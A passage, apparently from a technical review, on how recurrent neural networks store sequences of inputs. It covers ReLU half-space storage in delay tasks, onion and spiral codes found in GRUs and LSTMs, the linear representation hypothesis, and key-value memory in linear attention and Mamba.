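| Freedom of directions | Training can adjust each feature's direction separately | The recurrent weights generate every later direction from the first |
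| Time of readout | All features at once, each with its own readout | Only inputs of age k; newer ones must wait without affecting the output |
| Projection interference | A feature leaks into another feature's output | An input can also leak into its own output at the wrong time |
| Composition interference | Several features imitate another feature | Inputs at several times can also imitate an input at another time, and later states inherit the confusion |
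| Forgetting | Not needed, because the network computes a new state for each input | Needed to clear old inputs; gradual in a linear network if the delay is at least as long as the number of dimensions |

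## How do nonlinear units and sparse inputs change the way variables are stored?

Two neurons with linear recurrence and a linear readout can recover only about 30% of an input's variance after three steps, because each input leaks into the output while it is stored. Adding a ReLU to the output removes all the negative leakage. If nonzero inputs are rare enough, the same two neurons can then recover the input almost perfectly.

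### Waiting on the far side of the readout

Sharma and colleagues trained networks on the k-delay task that keep the linear recurrence but output ReLU(W_r h). Let aₛ again be the readout of an input of 1 at age s, now taken before the ReLU. When the state almost never holds two nonzero inputs at once, the expected error at each step is approximately

pν [(ReLU(aₖ) − 1)² + Σ ReLU(aₛ)² over all s ≠ k]

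A negative aₛ adds nothing to this error, so the network can hold an input anywhere in the half of the state space that points away from the readout. The researchers call this half the interference-free space. A linear network can also hide an input from the output, but only by storing it exactly perpendicular to the readout. In a two-dimensional state space, this limits the linear network to a single line, while the ReLU allows half the plane.

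Storing features in the half-space avoids interference only if their inputs are never negative. With a₁ = −0.656, an input of −1 gives a readout of +0.656, which the ReLU lets through. The repeat-copy networks of Karuvally and colleagues, whose inputs are −1 or 1, couldn't use this trick directly. A network could split each signed number into a positive and a negative part, but would then have twice as many features to store.

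In the network that reads along w₃, and whose state rotates by 90 degrees and shrinks to 0.9 of its length at each step, the ReLU removes the negative readouts at ages 1 and 5. But the leak at age 7 remains and is 0.66 times the size of the correct output.

A full turn takes four steps, so if each step multiplies lengths by ρ, this leak is ρ⁴ times the output due at that step, and faster decay makes it much smaller. With the later leaks at ages 11, 15 and so on included, and the best length chosen for the readout, the remaining error is ρ⁸ times the error from always outputting zero.

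| Length kept per step (ρ) | Leak at age 7, relative to the due output | Lowest error, relative to always outputting zero | Readout at age 1 before the ReLU, relative to the due output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.43 | −1.23 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.06 | −2.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.004 | −4.00 |

With a linear readout, the same rotation can't get below 0.75 at any decay rate. Under this calculation, which ignores noise and overlapping inputs, the fastest possible decay is best. At ρ = 0.5, only an eighth of the input is left when it is needed, so the readout must multiply it by about eight, which amplifies any noise in the state by the same factor.

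A longer delay makes the half-space harder to use. With a delay of 7, a quarter turn per step would point an input at the readout at age 3, when it is still 1/ρ⁴ times as long as at age 7. The network therefore has to fit the whole delay into about one turn. The best network that Sharma and colleagues found for this delay, with 90% of inputs at zero, turns the state by about 38 degrees per step. At least four consecutive ages then always fall on the readout's side, so the input due for output shares that side with three or more neighbours.

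### What happens when inputs are dense

The table below shows the best of 100 trained two-neuron networks for each combination of delay and sparsity. The angle is the total rotation between an input's arrival and the time the network must output it. The second number is the spectral radius, the largest eigenvalue magnitude of W_hh, which here is the factor ρ by which the state shrinks at each step.

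| Delay | No zeros | 70% zeros | 90% zeros | 99% zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79°, 0.67 | 274°, 0.56 | 268°, 0.46 | 273°, 0.35 |
| 3 | 82°, 0.76 | 269°, 0.56 | 270°, 0.47 | 270°, 0.43 |
| 5 | 86°, 0.84 | 797°, 0.90 | 257°, 0.76 | 232°, 0.48 |
| 7 | 94°, 0.89 | 107°, 0.91 | 265°, 0.87 | 248°, 0.76 |

The directions that matter fit into a cone of roughly 90 degrees when no input is zero, and the network behaves much like a linear one. When most inputs are zero, they spread over about 270 degrees and pass through the free half-space on the way to the readout. At a delay of 3, the trained network turns by 90 degrees per step, the same quarter turn as in the example.

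Sharma and colleagues also tested 200 levels of sparsity for a delay of 7, training 1,000 networks at each level. The angle changed abruptly as sparsity rose, which they call a phase transition. The one unusual entry in the table, 797 degrees at a delay of 5, comes from a network that goes round more than twice.

They conjecture that composition interference keeps networks with dense inputs out of the free half-space. The quarter turn shows how this could happen. Let ρ = 0.7, and scale the readout so that an input of 1 gives an output of 1 when it is due. If a second input of 1 arrives two steps after the first, it is at age 1 when the first is due and contributes −2.04. The sum is −1.04, so the ReLU returns zero and the first input is lost.

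A waiting input causes no error when it is alone in the state, but it can cancel another input that is due. If all inputs are nonzero and average 0.5, the sum before the ReLU averages about −0.69, so this network would output zero most of the time. Faster decay makes this worse because it makes the newer input larger relative to the older one.

Collisions quickly become rare as inputs get sparser. At ρ = 0.47, an input shrinks below 1% of its length within seven steps. The chance that a seven-step window contains two or more nonzero inputs is 67% when 70% of inputs are zero, 15% when 90% are, and 0.2% when 99% are.

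The pattern in the table also fits the conjecture. With a longer delay, more waiting inputs could cancel the one that is due, so the inputs should need to be sparser before the network switches to the half-space. With 70% zeros and a delay of 2, the two newer inputs are both zero 49% of the time, and the network uses the half-space. At a delay of 7, the seven newer inputs are all zero only 8% of the time, and the network doesn't use it. With 90% zeros, that rises to 48%, and the network switches to the half-space. This is only a consistency check, and nobody has tested the conjecture by removing composition interference while holding everything else fixed.

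The spectral radius is lower when inputs are sparse. Sharma and colleagues suggest that dense inputs produce more leaks, so the network needs longer feature directions for the due input to outweigh them. The cancellation in the quarter turn is another possible reason. The radius also generally rises with the delay, since an input has to last longer. At a radius of 0.45, only 0.4% of an input's length would be left after seven steps, compared with 15% at 0.76.

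### Forgetting an input at once

A linear network can erase an input abruptly only if the delay is shorter than the number of dimensions. With a ReLU in the recurrence as well, a network can do so at longer delays. Sharma and colleagues write this network as

h(t) = W_uh u(t) + W_hh ReLU(h(t−1))

y(t) = ReLU(W_r h(t))

The state h is the value before the ReLU, so its entries can be negative. At the next step, the ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. If the recurrence maps a stored input to a state with no positive entries, the ReLU outputs all zeros and the input is lost.

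Two nonlinear neurons can delay an isolated input by two steps without error, although no two-dimensional linear network can. This works, for example, when W_hh has rows (1, −0.5) and (2, −2), an input of 1 enters as (1, 1), and the readout weights are (−2, 2).

| Age | State | State after the ReLU | Readout before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | −1 | 0 |
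| 2 (due) | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The input is stored where its readout is zero or negative. It appears in the readout once and is gone two steps later. Any other positive input gives the same rows multiplied by its value, because ReLU(cx) = c ReLU(x) for positive c.

Two inputs can still interfere with each other. If inputs of 1 arrive at steps 1 and 2, the state at step 3 is (0.5, 1) + (0.5, 0) = (1, 1), the same state that a single new input would leave. The network therefore outputs a single 1 at step 5, when it should output 1 at steps 3 and 4. Inputs two steps apart do not interfere. If they are three steps apart, the second arrives when the first has left the state at (0, −1), and the sum is (1, 0). One step later the state is (1, 2), whereas adding the separate states for the two inputs would give (0.5, 0).

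In a network with this recurrence, an input therefore has a fixed direction at each age only while it is the only input in the state. Sharma and colleagues prove that feature directions exist in the limit of extreme sparsity, but their proof requires that there be no bias and no negative inputs. It would not work for tanh, because doubling an input doesn't double its tanh.

With a delay of 5 and 99% of inputs at zero, the best two-neuron network learned to store every input that was not yet due in the free half-space. Only the input that was due lay outside it, and older inputs disappeared. The directions for inputs not yet due often lay in the quadrant where both neurons are positive, because the ReLU would otherwise erase part of them.

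Sharma and colleagues extended their test of 12 combinations of delay and sparsity to nonlinear networks, with criteria adapted to each kind, and most training runs didn't meet them. Between 21% and 54% of the networks with linear recurrence and a ReLU readout passed, and between 8% and 31% of those with a ReLU in both the recurrence and the readout.

The first range probably understates how many networks reached a good arrangement. The criteria require a spectral radius above 0.5, but in at least seven of the same 12 combinations, the best networks in the earlier experiment had radii from 0.35 to 0.48 and so would not have met them. This doesn't explain the low shares for the fully nonlinear networks, because their criteria don't involve the spectral radius.

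### Keeping fewer features for longer

When a network is short of space, storing more features means storing them for less time. Sharma and colleagues gave a two-neuron network with ReLUs in both places five features that differed slightly in importance and were zero 99% of the time.

| Delay | Features kept | Ages per feature | Feature-age pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
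| 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

At a delay of 0, the five features form the pentagon described by Elhage and colleagues. As the delay grows, the network drops whole features rather than holding all of them for part of the time. Losing a feature one step before it is due leaves the error as high as never storing it, and the feature can interfere with the others in the meantime. At a delay of 3, two features would need eight pairs, more than any network in the table holds.

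The features' importances range only from 1 to 0.89, so low importance doesn't explain why the network drops some of them. The researchers note that a network sometimes keeps a less important feature instead of the most important one, presumably because of how it was initialized.

The paper relates these results to the dispute in psychology over whether working memory consists of slots or a shared resource, and says its networks show both. Each age has its own direction, like a slot, but features compete for limited space, as they would with a shared resource. In the smallest networks, the all-or-none pattern looks more like slots.

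Networks with wider hidden states store more features. In a 2-delay task with ten features, a network with 2 neurons represented two features well, one with 5 neurons represented many more with some interference, and one with 10 neurons represented all ten with almost none. The 10-neuron network had to hold 30 feature-age pairs, three times its number of dimensions. Nearly all the unwanted readouts were negative, and the ReLU removed those.

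The largest test used 1,000 networks with 100 neurons each, 75 features and a delay of 2, which makes 225 pairs. In every network, the average readout of features that weren't due was negative. The networks with the lowest error also had a positive average readout for features that were due.

This supports the idea that larger networks use the free half-space, but averages are a weak measure of it. Each one combines thousands of readouts, so many individual leaks could be positive even when the average is negative. The averages also don't show how many of the 75 features a network kept. A hundred dimensions can store 33 features for three steps without overlap, so we need that count to know how much superposition the networks used. Shi and colleagues also leave open how common and stable these arrangements are at larger widths.

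Some of the large networks learned a negative average readout even for features that were due. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the ReLU blocked the training signal. If a due feature's readout is negative, the ReLU outputs zero, and a small change to the weights leaves the output at zero, so there is no gradient to correct the error. When they used a leaky ReLU, which lets a fraction of each negative value through, no network had this problem.

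### When inputs are related

The analysis of the free half-space also assumes that inputs at different times are independent. When they are correlated, a leak can be an advantage. Suppose a linear network should output the input from three steps ago but instead outputs the average of the inputs from two and three steps ago. If the inputs are independent and have variance 1, the mean squared error is 0.5. If neighbouring inputs have a correlation of 0.9, the error falls to 0.05, because the wrong input is nearly equal to the right one. François and colleagues found the same benefit for networks that blur inputs over many steps.

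Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in feedforward networks in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in Wikipedia passages, and trained a network with a narrow hidden layer and a ReLU output to reconstruct each passage's list of words. The network stored related words along similar directions, so a word in a passage also raised the outputs for related words, which were often in the passage too. For example, "December" raised the output for "Christmas".

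One network relied heavily on such leaks from related words to reconstruct the word "Beatles". It barely reconstructed the word when given "Beatles" alone, but in real passages it accounted for more than half of the word's variance. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the output. Prieto and colleagues conclude that the same network can use helpful leaks and filter out harmful ones.

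In linear superposition, feature directions overlap in a space with fewer dimensions than features, but a linear decoder still recovers a feature accurately. This can happen when the features depend on each other. No readout can recover three numbers from two neurons if the numbers can take any values, but if the third always equals the first, only two unknowns remain and two neurons are enough. In the Wikipedia network, a linear decoder recovered 98% of the variance of the twelve months, although none of their directions were perpendicular.

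Correlation was more useful when the hidden layer was narrower. In a simpler test with 12 features whose correlations formed a ring, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, as a linear network does. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it instead arranged them in pairs of opposite directions, and the ReLU removed the interference. A penalty on squared weights also favoured the arrangements that use correlation, because they need smaller weights.

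None of these networks has a memory, so the results don't show what a recurrent network would do. They suggest correlation over time could matter in two ways. Neighbouring ages could share a direction when neighbouring inputs are similar, which would save space. But if nonzero inputs come in bursts, other nonzero inputs will often be stored alongside the due input, and those waiting in the free half-space will tend to cancel it. Networks might then keep the dense arrangement even when most inputs are zero, so average sparsity alone wouldn't be enough to predict which arrangement a network learns.

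### How training affects the mechanism

Sharma and colleagues usually selected the networks with the lowest error, and they used the same learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates during training, in all of their experiments. Other work shows that the learning rate can help determine how a network stores information.

Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained more than 35,000 tanh networks to receive one of two cues and, after a delay, respond on the matching channel. The networks timed the response in one of two ways. Some formed slow points, regions where the state barely moves, and the state took the right amount of time to drift through them. Others formed a limit cycle, a closed loop that the state keeps going around. During a trial, both kinds of network produced the same response, and their neurons became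 active one after another. They differed only after the trial, when the networks with slow points settled down and those with limit cycles kept repeating the sequence.

Slow points appeared mainly with short delays and small learning rates, and limit cycles with longer delays or larger learning rates. Beyond a certain combination of delay and learning rate, networks learned nothing. In one network, slow points formed first and became a limit cycle as training continued.

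To explain the pattern, Kurtkaya and colleagues analysed a simple equation for each mechanism. The largest learning rate that works is proportional to the delay raised to a power between −4 and −5 for slow points, and between −2 and −3 for limit cycles. Doubling the delay therefore reduces this maximum by a factor of 16 to 32 for slow points and 4 to 8 for limit cycles. In the trained networks, the power was about −2.4.

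When the networks also had to stop responding and stay silent for a short time, they learned only limit cycles. This makes sense because a network whose state settled in the region that produces the response would keep responding, while a limit cycle moves the state back out of that region.

These networks had to store only which of two cues they received and how much time had passed, so they weren't short of space and the experiment doesn't test superposition. But it shows that the task and the architecture don't fully determine the mechanism. No one has tested whether the switch between dense and sparse arrangements happens at the same sparsity with other learning rates.

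### Tasks that combine what they store

In the k-delay task, a network must return its inputs unchanged. We can find how much memory this requires by counting feature-age pairs, but a task that combines inputs may require much less.

*Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs* (Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues, 2025) uses a delayed addition task. The network receives a stream of random numbers on one channel and two marker pulses on another. At the end, it must output the sum of the two numbers that coincided with the pulses. A linear network can't do this because it would add a fixed multiple of every number in the stream, including the unmarked ones.

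Some of the networks had recurrent weights of rank one, so the recurrence carried only one number from step to step. They solved the task by forming an approximate line attractor, a line of states where the network can stay almost still. The line covers values from 0 to 2, the full range of possible sums. Because one number can't hold both marked inputs separately, the network has to store the first and add the second when it arrives.

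Such a network therefore stores the running total, which needs only one direction however long the trial lasts. If the network instead had to return both numbers in order after a fixed delay, it would need a direction for each possible age of an input, and a long delay would create pressure toward temporal superposition. Sequence length alone doesn't determine how many variables a network must hold, so a prediction about superposition has to start from what information the task requires later.

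## What happens when stored variables do not lie along fixed directions?

In the repeat copy task, a network can't save space by keeping a running total. For 16 vectors of five numbers each, the linear circuit needs 16 × 5 = 80 dimensions, but Karuvally and colleagues report a trained network that seems to do the task with 63.

### Eighty bits in 63 dimensions

The theory predicts 80 lasting eigenvalues for this task, five at each of 16 evenly spaced angles. One trained network matched the prediction, and its variable memories showed the inputs clearly. Another network had eigenvalues at the same 16 angles, but only three or four at each. Its variable memories had four dimensions instead of five, and projecting the hidden state onto them didn't produce readable contents.

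Karuvally and colleagues think this network used a nonlinear code, which they have observed when a network has few spare dimensions or the weight penalty is high. The unreadable picture isn't enough to establish that the code was nonlinear, because four coordinates can't show five independent values separately even with a linear code.

The signs of the outputs give a stronger argument. Suppose the code and the readout are both linear, so the output for bit i is a weighted sum of all the stored bits:

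yᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ bⱼ

For yᵢ to have the right sign whatever the other bits are, Mᵢᵢ must be larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other weights in its row. Otherwise, some combination of the other bits could make the sign wrong. A matrix with this property in every row always has an inverse, so 80 bits need 80 dimensions. With 63 dimensions, any linear code will decode at least one sign wrongly for some combinations of bits. If the loss were spread evenly across the bits, each sign would still be right about 97% of the time, but about two of the 80 would be wrong in a typical sequence.

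A nonlinear network can avoid these errors because each bit is either −1 or 1. Suppose one neuron stores two bits, a and b, in its activity h = 0.2a + 0.1b. Then h is 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 or −0.3, and each value identifies one pair of bits. The sign of h is the sign of a, so a second neuron with activity tanh(30h) holds a to within 0.005. If a third neuron receives 10h minus twice the second neuron's activity, its total input is almost exactly b.

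This decoding takes two extra neurons to save one. But the network outputs only one vector at a time, so it could use the same decoding neurons for all 16 vectors.

Karuvally and colleagues didn't identify the code their network used, and it may be quite different. The eigenvalues kept their 16 angles, so the vectors probably still moved around a ring and the compression was probably within each vector.

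### Looking for a subspace for each token

In the sum 0.2a + 0.1b, both bits lie along the same direction and differ only in scale. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code of this kind in trained GRUs. A GRU updates its hidden state by

h(t) = (1 − z) ⊙ h(t−1) + z ⊙ v

where v is the candidate for new content, and the update gate z has a number between 0 and 1 for each neuron.

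The network reads between one and nine random tokens from a set of 30, followed by a marker, and must then output them in the same order. At each output step, it receives its own previous output as input. The researchers trained five networks at each of six widths, from 48 to 1,024 neurons. On average, the 48-neuron networks repeated 95% of the test sequences without error, the 64-neuron networks 97%, and the larger ones were almost perfect.

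The first hypothesis was that the network stores each position's token in its own linear subspace. To test it, Csordás and colleagues used a version of distributed alignment search that also learns which rotated coordinates belong to which position. They copied the subspaces for about half of the positions from one sequence's state into another's and checked whether the network then output the expected mixture of tokens. It did for 91% of sequences at a width of 512 and for all of them at 1,024, but for only 18% at 256 and at most 1% at smaller widths.

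They then tested whether the subspaces hold pairs of neighbouring tokens (bigrams). A network could store the sequence d, a, c as the pairs (d, a) and (a, c). After the network outputs a and receives a back as input, it can find the pair that starts with a and output c. If a occurs twice, the network needs another mechanism to choose between the pairs. Swapping pairs worked 97% of the time at a width of 256 and 54% at 128, but only 1% at 48 and 64.

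The paper's introduction lists 128 among the widths at which networks store each position in a separate linear subspace, but the measured accuracy for such subspaces at that width is 0.01. The results support separate subspaces only at widths of 512 and 1,024.

### The onion code

The update gates gave a clue to what the smallest networks were doing. In a network with 1,024 neurons, the gates of different neurons closed sharply at different positions, so a group of neurons stopped changing after each token, whereas in a network with 64 neurons, all the gates closed gradually and together.

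Suppose the gate is fully open for the first token and at 0.1 for the second. The state then keeps 90% of the first token and adds 10% of the second. The network adds each token at a smaller scale than the one before, so a token's scale shows its position. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network must peel off the token with the largest scale before it can read the next.

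Here is a small example with three possible tokens in two dimensions:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.50, 0.87), C = (−0.50, −0.87)

The first token is scaled by 1 and the second by 0.1, so the sequence A, B gives the state A + 0.1B = (0.95, 0.09). The table shows the state's dot product with each token.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original state | 0.95 | −0.40 | −0.55 |
| After subtracting A | −0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

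The network outputs A because A has the largest dot product with the state. It then receives A as input and subtracts it from the state, which leaves 0.1B. Now B has the largest dot product, so the network outputs B. The reversed sequence B, A gives the state (−0.40, 0.87), from which the network would output B first.

Both tokens affect the reading along any direction in this space, but changing the first token from A to B moves the reading ten times as far as making the same change to the second. For example, the dot product with B is −0.40 for the sequence A, B and 0.95 for the sequence B, A, even though B is the second token only in the first sequence. No linear readout can identify the second token, although the first is easy to read.

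For longer sequences, the scales must fall fast enough that all the later tokens together can't outweigh the current one. Csordás and colleagues built a toy model in which each token has 0.4 times the scale of the one before. The later tokens add up to at most 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … = 0.67 times the current one. With a ratio above 0.5, the later tokens in a long enough sequence could outweigh the current one. During output, the toy model repeats the same scales with a negative sign, so when each output token is fed back in, adding it removes that token from the state. All five trained copies of the model were perfectly accurate on the validation data.

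The code needs high numerical precision, as did the neuron that stored a series of digits in one number. At a ratio of 0.4, the ninth token has a scale of only 0.0007, and an error of that size would barely affect the first token but could make the ninth unreadable. The GRUs still learned onion codes with 16-bit numbers that keep only two or three significant digits. The researchers suggest that this works because many neurons hold redundant copies.

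### Replacing one layer

To test whether the GRUs used this code, Csordás and colleagues replaced one token at a time. They learned a vector E for each token, then added the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors at the scale for position j:

h′ = h + s(j) ⊙ (E_new − E_old), where s(j) = gγʲ + βj + b

Each neuron has its own values of g, γ, β and b, and each token's vector E is the same at every position. The GRU's weights stay fixed. The table compares this onion intervention with the two kinds of subspace swap.

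| Width | Subspace for each token | Subspace for each pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Setting γ and β to 1, which removes the exponential decay, reduced accuracy to 21%. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the single-token test swaps about half the tokens at once, while the other two change one token at a time. This difference might lower the single-token scores at middle widths, but it can't explain the failures at widths 48 and 64, where the pair swaps failed too.

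The onion intervention also works in the large networks that have a subspace for each position. The researchers think this is because the gates in those networks also close in order. The formula can roughly imitate gates that close sharply by using a different decay rate for each neuron. A high onion score therefore doesn't rule out separate subspaces.

When new decoders were trained on the final hidden states of the 64-neuron networks, a linear decoder recovered 1% of the sequences and a small feedforward network recovered 4%. A GRU decoder recovered 98% when it received its own outputs as input, but only 25% when it didn't.

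Csordás and colleagues conclude that a decoder without this feedback can't read an onion code. That seems too strong, because repeatedly finding and subtracting the largest token is a fixed computation that a large enough feedforward network could also perform. The experiment shows that ordinary training didn't produce such a decoder.

### Is the onion code caused by lack of space?

Csordás and colleagues suggest that small networks use the onion code because it requires them to distinguish fewer directions. With 30 tokens and nine positions, a separate direction for each combination would require 270 directions, whereas the onion code needs only 30, used at different scales.

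But networks with 64 neurons can also learn a more linear code. 64-neuron GRUs trained without their own outputs as input still repeated the sequences almost perfectly. Swapping pairs worked 95% of the time in these networks, while the onion intervention worked only 41% of the time. With 128 neurons, the networks had a separate subspace for each token, and swaps were 100% accurate. Whether a GRU learns an onion code therefore depends on feedback as well as width, because feedback gives the network the token to subtract.

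The onion code suits recall in order or in reverse order, but it doesn't give direct access to arbitrary positions. The variable binding circuit can combine the oldest and newest values in one step, whereas a network with an onion code would normally have to peel off all the values in between.

### Codes that also rotate

Real sequences have more structure than random ones, in which every token is equally likely at every position. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) examined an LSTM with 128 units that reads an English word as a series of phonemes (speech sounds) and then repeats it. The network had learned the 30,000 most frequent English words.

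The researchers measured how much each phoneme changed the network's state. Later phonemes changed it less, as expected in an onion code, and this decline did not appear in untrained networks. But the direction of the change also depended on position. The same phoneme changed the state in similar directions at neighbouring positions and in nearly perpendicular directions at distant ones. In a pure onion code, each phoneme's direction would be the same at every position.

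Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a spiral code, in which a phoneme's direction rotates as its scale shrinks. In their formula, the neurons' scales rotate in pairs as they decay, so a single neuron's scale can pass through zero and change sign. They replaced one phoneme in the state and checked whether the network produced the expected sequence.

| Intervention | Real word to made-up word | Made-up word to real word |
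|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Subspace for each pair of positions | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Onion | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Spiral | 0.72 | 0.93 |

The spiral's advantage was largest from the fourth position onward, where the onion's scales are hard to tell apart. To check whether the rotation was responsible, the researchers tested the same decaying scale without the rotation, and accuracy for changes from real to made-up words fell from 0.72 to 0.64.

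The spiral is still an approximation. Fitting the scales with no fixed pattern across positions gave an accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.73 for the spiral in the same test. Starting from the network's own input vectors for the phonemes raised the spiral's accuracy from 0.72 to 0.81, a gain as large as the one from the rotation.

Some failures have little to do with how the state stores position. When Momeni and colleagues excluded made-up words containing a three-phoneme sequence that was not in the training words, the spiral's accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.87. The decoder had evidently learned which sounds follow each other in English, so it sometimes failed to produce an unfamiliar sequence.

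The spiral code falls between the onion code and separate subspaces. With no rotation, all positions share one set of directions, and with large enough rotations, different positions could have perpendicular directions. Momeni and colleagues suggest testing whether the rotation between positions grows with the width of the network. If it does, that would explain why subspaces appear only in the larger GRUs. So far, the evidence for a spiral comes from a single LSTM.

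They also analysed recordings from 59 electrodes in the auditory cortex of people listening to sentences. The change in activity from one phoneme to the next got smaller later in a word, even among phonemes that were about equally predictable. This fits both the onion and the spiral, and the data were too limited to tell them apart by testing for rotation. The result also doesn't show that the brain uses the size of the change to track position.

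### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that neural networks represent features as directions. The strong form is that all features are represented this way, and the weak form is that some are. Csordás and colleagues present the onion code as a counterexample to the strong form. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, accept it as one, along with the circular representation of the days of the week in language models. They add that no counterexample can refute the weak form, because its defenders can always say that the feature isn't one of those represented as directions.

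Whether the onion code counts as nonlinear depends on what "linear" means. The state in the example is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each combination of token and position. Token A contributes the vector A in first position and 0.1A in second position, so the two vectors have the same direction but different lengths. In the usual linear picture, a longer vector along a feature's direction means more of that feature, whereas here it means the token came earlier.

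*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two parts of the hypothesis: that the state is a linear combination of features, and that a linear readout can recover them. Only the first is true of the onion code in the example, while both are true of the variable binding circuit.

The difference between the two conditions affects how wide a network must be. Shi and colleagues report that the width must grow almost as the square of the number of features active at once if one linear decoder is to recover every combination of active features. With compressed sensing, the width can grow roughly in proportion to that number.

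Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general hypothesis with narrower claims. Each claim should specify the model, the place in the model, the feature, the data, and whether the feature can only be read or the network also uses it. The onion example shows why this is useful, since a linear readout can identify the first token in the state but not the second. Whether a linear readout can identify a token can also depend on the network's width and on whether the network receives its own output.

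Direction-based methods can therefore miss information that a network has, such as the tokens in the 64-neuron GRUs. Linear methods alone would not have explained how the smallest networks solve the task.

### How flexible should the search be?

Allowing any nonlinear map would create a different problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replace the rotation in distributed alignment search with an arbitrary reversible function. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a function can match any network to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different hidden states, so no information about the input is lost.

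They also demonstrated the problem in practice by using nonlinear maps to reach 100% intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, when testing for an algorithm that identifies which person in a sentence receives something. The models couldn't do the task, so the maps must have supplied the computation. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal tests of this kind are uninformative without some assumption about how networks encode information.

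The onion intervention assumes one vector for each token and a simple formula for the scale at each position. For a 64-neuron GRU, it has 30 × 64 = 1,920 parameters for the tokens and 4 × 64 = 256 for the scales. A general rotation of 64 dimensions has 2,016 adjustable angles, so the onion intervention is about as flexible as an ordinary subspace search. It can also fail, and mostly did in the 64-neuron GRUs that didn't receive their own outputs. Its 87% accuracy in the GRUs with feedback is therefore much better evidence than the 100% that an unrestricted map can reach on a random network.

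## Do today's large recurrent models store variables this way?

Most large language models are transformers, which keep a separate record of every token (a word or piece of a word) they have processed, so their memory grows with the text. Mamba, RWKV and Gated DeltaNet are recurrent alternatives with a fixed-size memory. Their space is limited, as in a small recurrent network, but they organise it differently.

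No one appears to have extracted variable memories from a language-scale recurrent model. The clearest evidence about how these models store values comes from small models trained on lookup tasks and from one attempt to decompose the state of a language model.

### A state made of keys and values

A transformer's attention layer computes a key k, a value v and a query q from each token. It compares the current query with every earlier key and returns a weighted sum of the earlier values. The weights normally go through a softmax, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so the result is

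Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · q) = (Σ vᵢ kᵢᵀ) q = S q

The layer doesn't have to store the keys and values separately, because the matrix S = Σ vᵢ kᵢᵀ is enough to compute the output for any query. Each new token adds the matrix v kᵀ to S, which contains the product of every entry of v with every entry of k. This is Smolensky's tensor product from the 1980s, with keys as roles and values as fillers.

In the variable binding circuit, a variable is defined by its age, so the network has to move every value at every step. Linear attention instead identifies each value by the key stored with it, so the values can stay where they are and different keys keep them apart.

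Mamba has a similar state. It is a state space model, which means that its recurrence is linear in the state, although the weights of the recurrence depend on the current token. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, write the update for one channel (one entry of the value) as

h(t) = A(t) ⊙ h(t−1) + x(t) B(t), with output h(t) · C(t)

B acts as the key, C as the query, and the numbers x from all the channels together as the value. The factors in A determine how much of each entry is kept. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) describes how a gate computed from the token sets these factors, so that a high gate value nearly resets the state in favour of the new token and a low one preserves the state. Because A multiplies each entry separately, it gives the coordinate axes the same special role that gates give them in an LSTM.

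### How much the stored values interfere

Suppose a state stores the number 3 under the key k₁ = (1, 0) and the number 5 under the key k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). With single numbers as values, S is just a row:

S = 3 (1, 0) + 5 (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 4)

Reading with k₁ gives 6 instead of 3, because the two keys have a dot product of 0.6 and the reading picks up crosstalk of 0.6 × 5. For keys of length one, reading with kⱼ returns

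S kⱼ = vⱼ + Σ (kᵢ · kⱼ) vᵢ over all i ≠ j

The two keys are linearly independent, so the query (1, −0.75) would return exactly 3. But that query depends on both keys, and the layer computes its query from the current token without using the other keys in the state. So linear attention can have crosstalk even when the state has room to keep every value separate.

The size of the crosstalk depends on how much the keys overlap. If the keys are random vectors of length one in d dimensions, and the first axis points along kⱼ, then the dot product of another key with kⱼ is that key's first coordinate. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1 and are equal on average, so the mean squared overlap is 1/d. If the state holds n pairs whose values have length one and are unrelated to each other, the mean squared length of the crosstalk is (n − 1)/d. With 128 dimensions, the crosstalk is about a quarter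 as long as the wanted value for 10 pairs, and equally long for 129.

A language model doesn't need the exact value if it only has to choose the right token. Let N be the number of dimensions for keys and D the number for values. The model compares the retrieved vector with the vector for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary. The correct token gets a reading of about 1. For a wrong token, each unwanted pair contributes a product of two random overlaps, one between keys and one between values, with a mean square of 1/(ND). The wanted value also overlaps with the wrong token's vector, which adds 1/D. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore about

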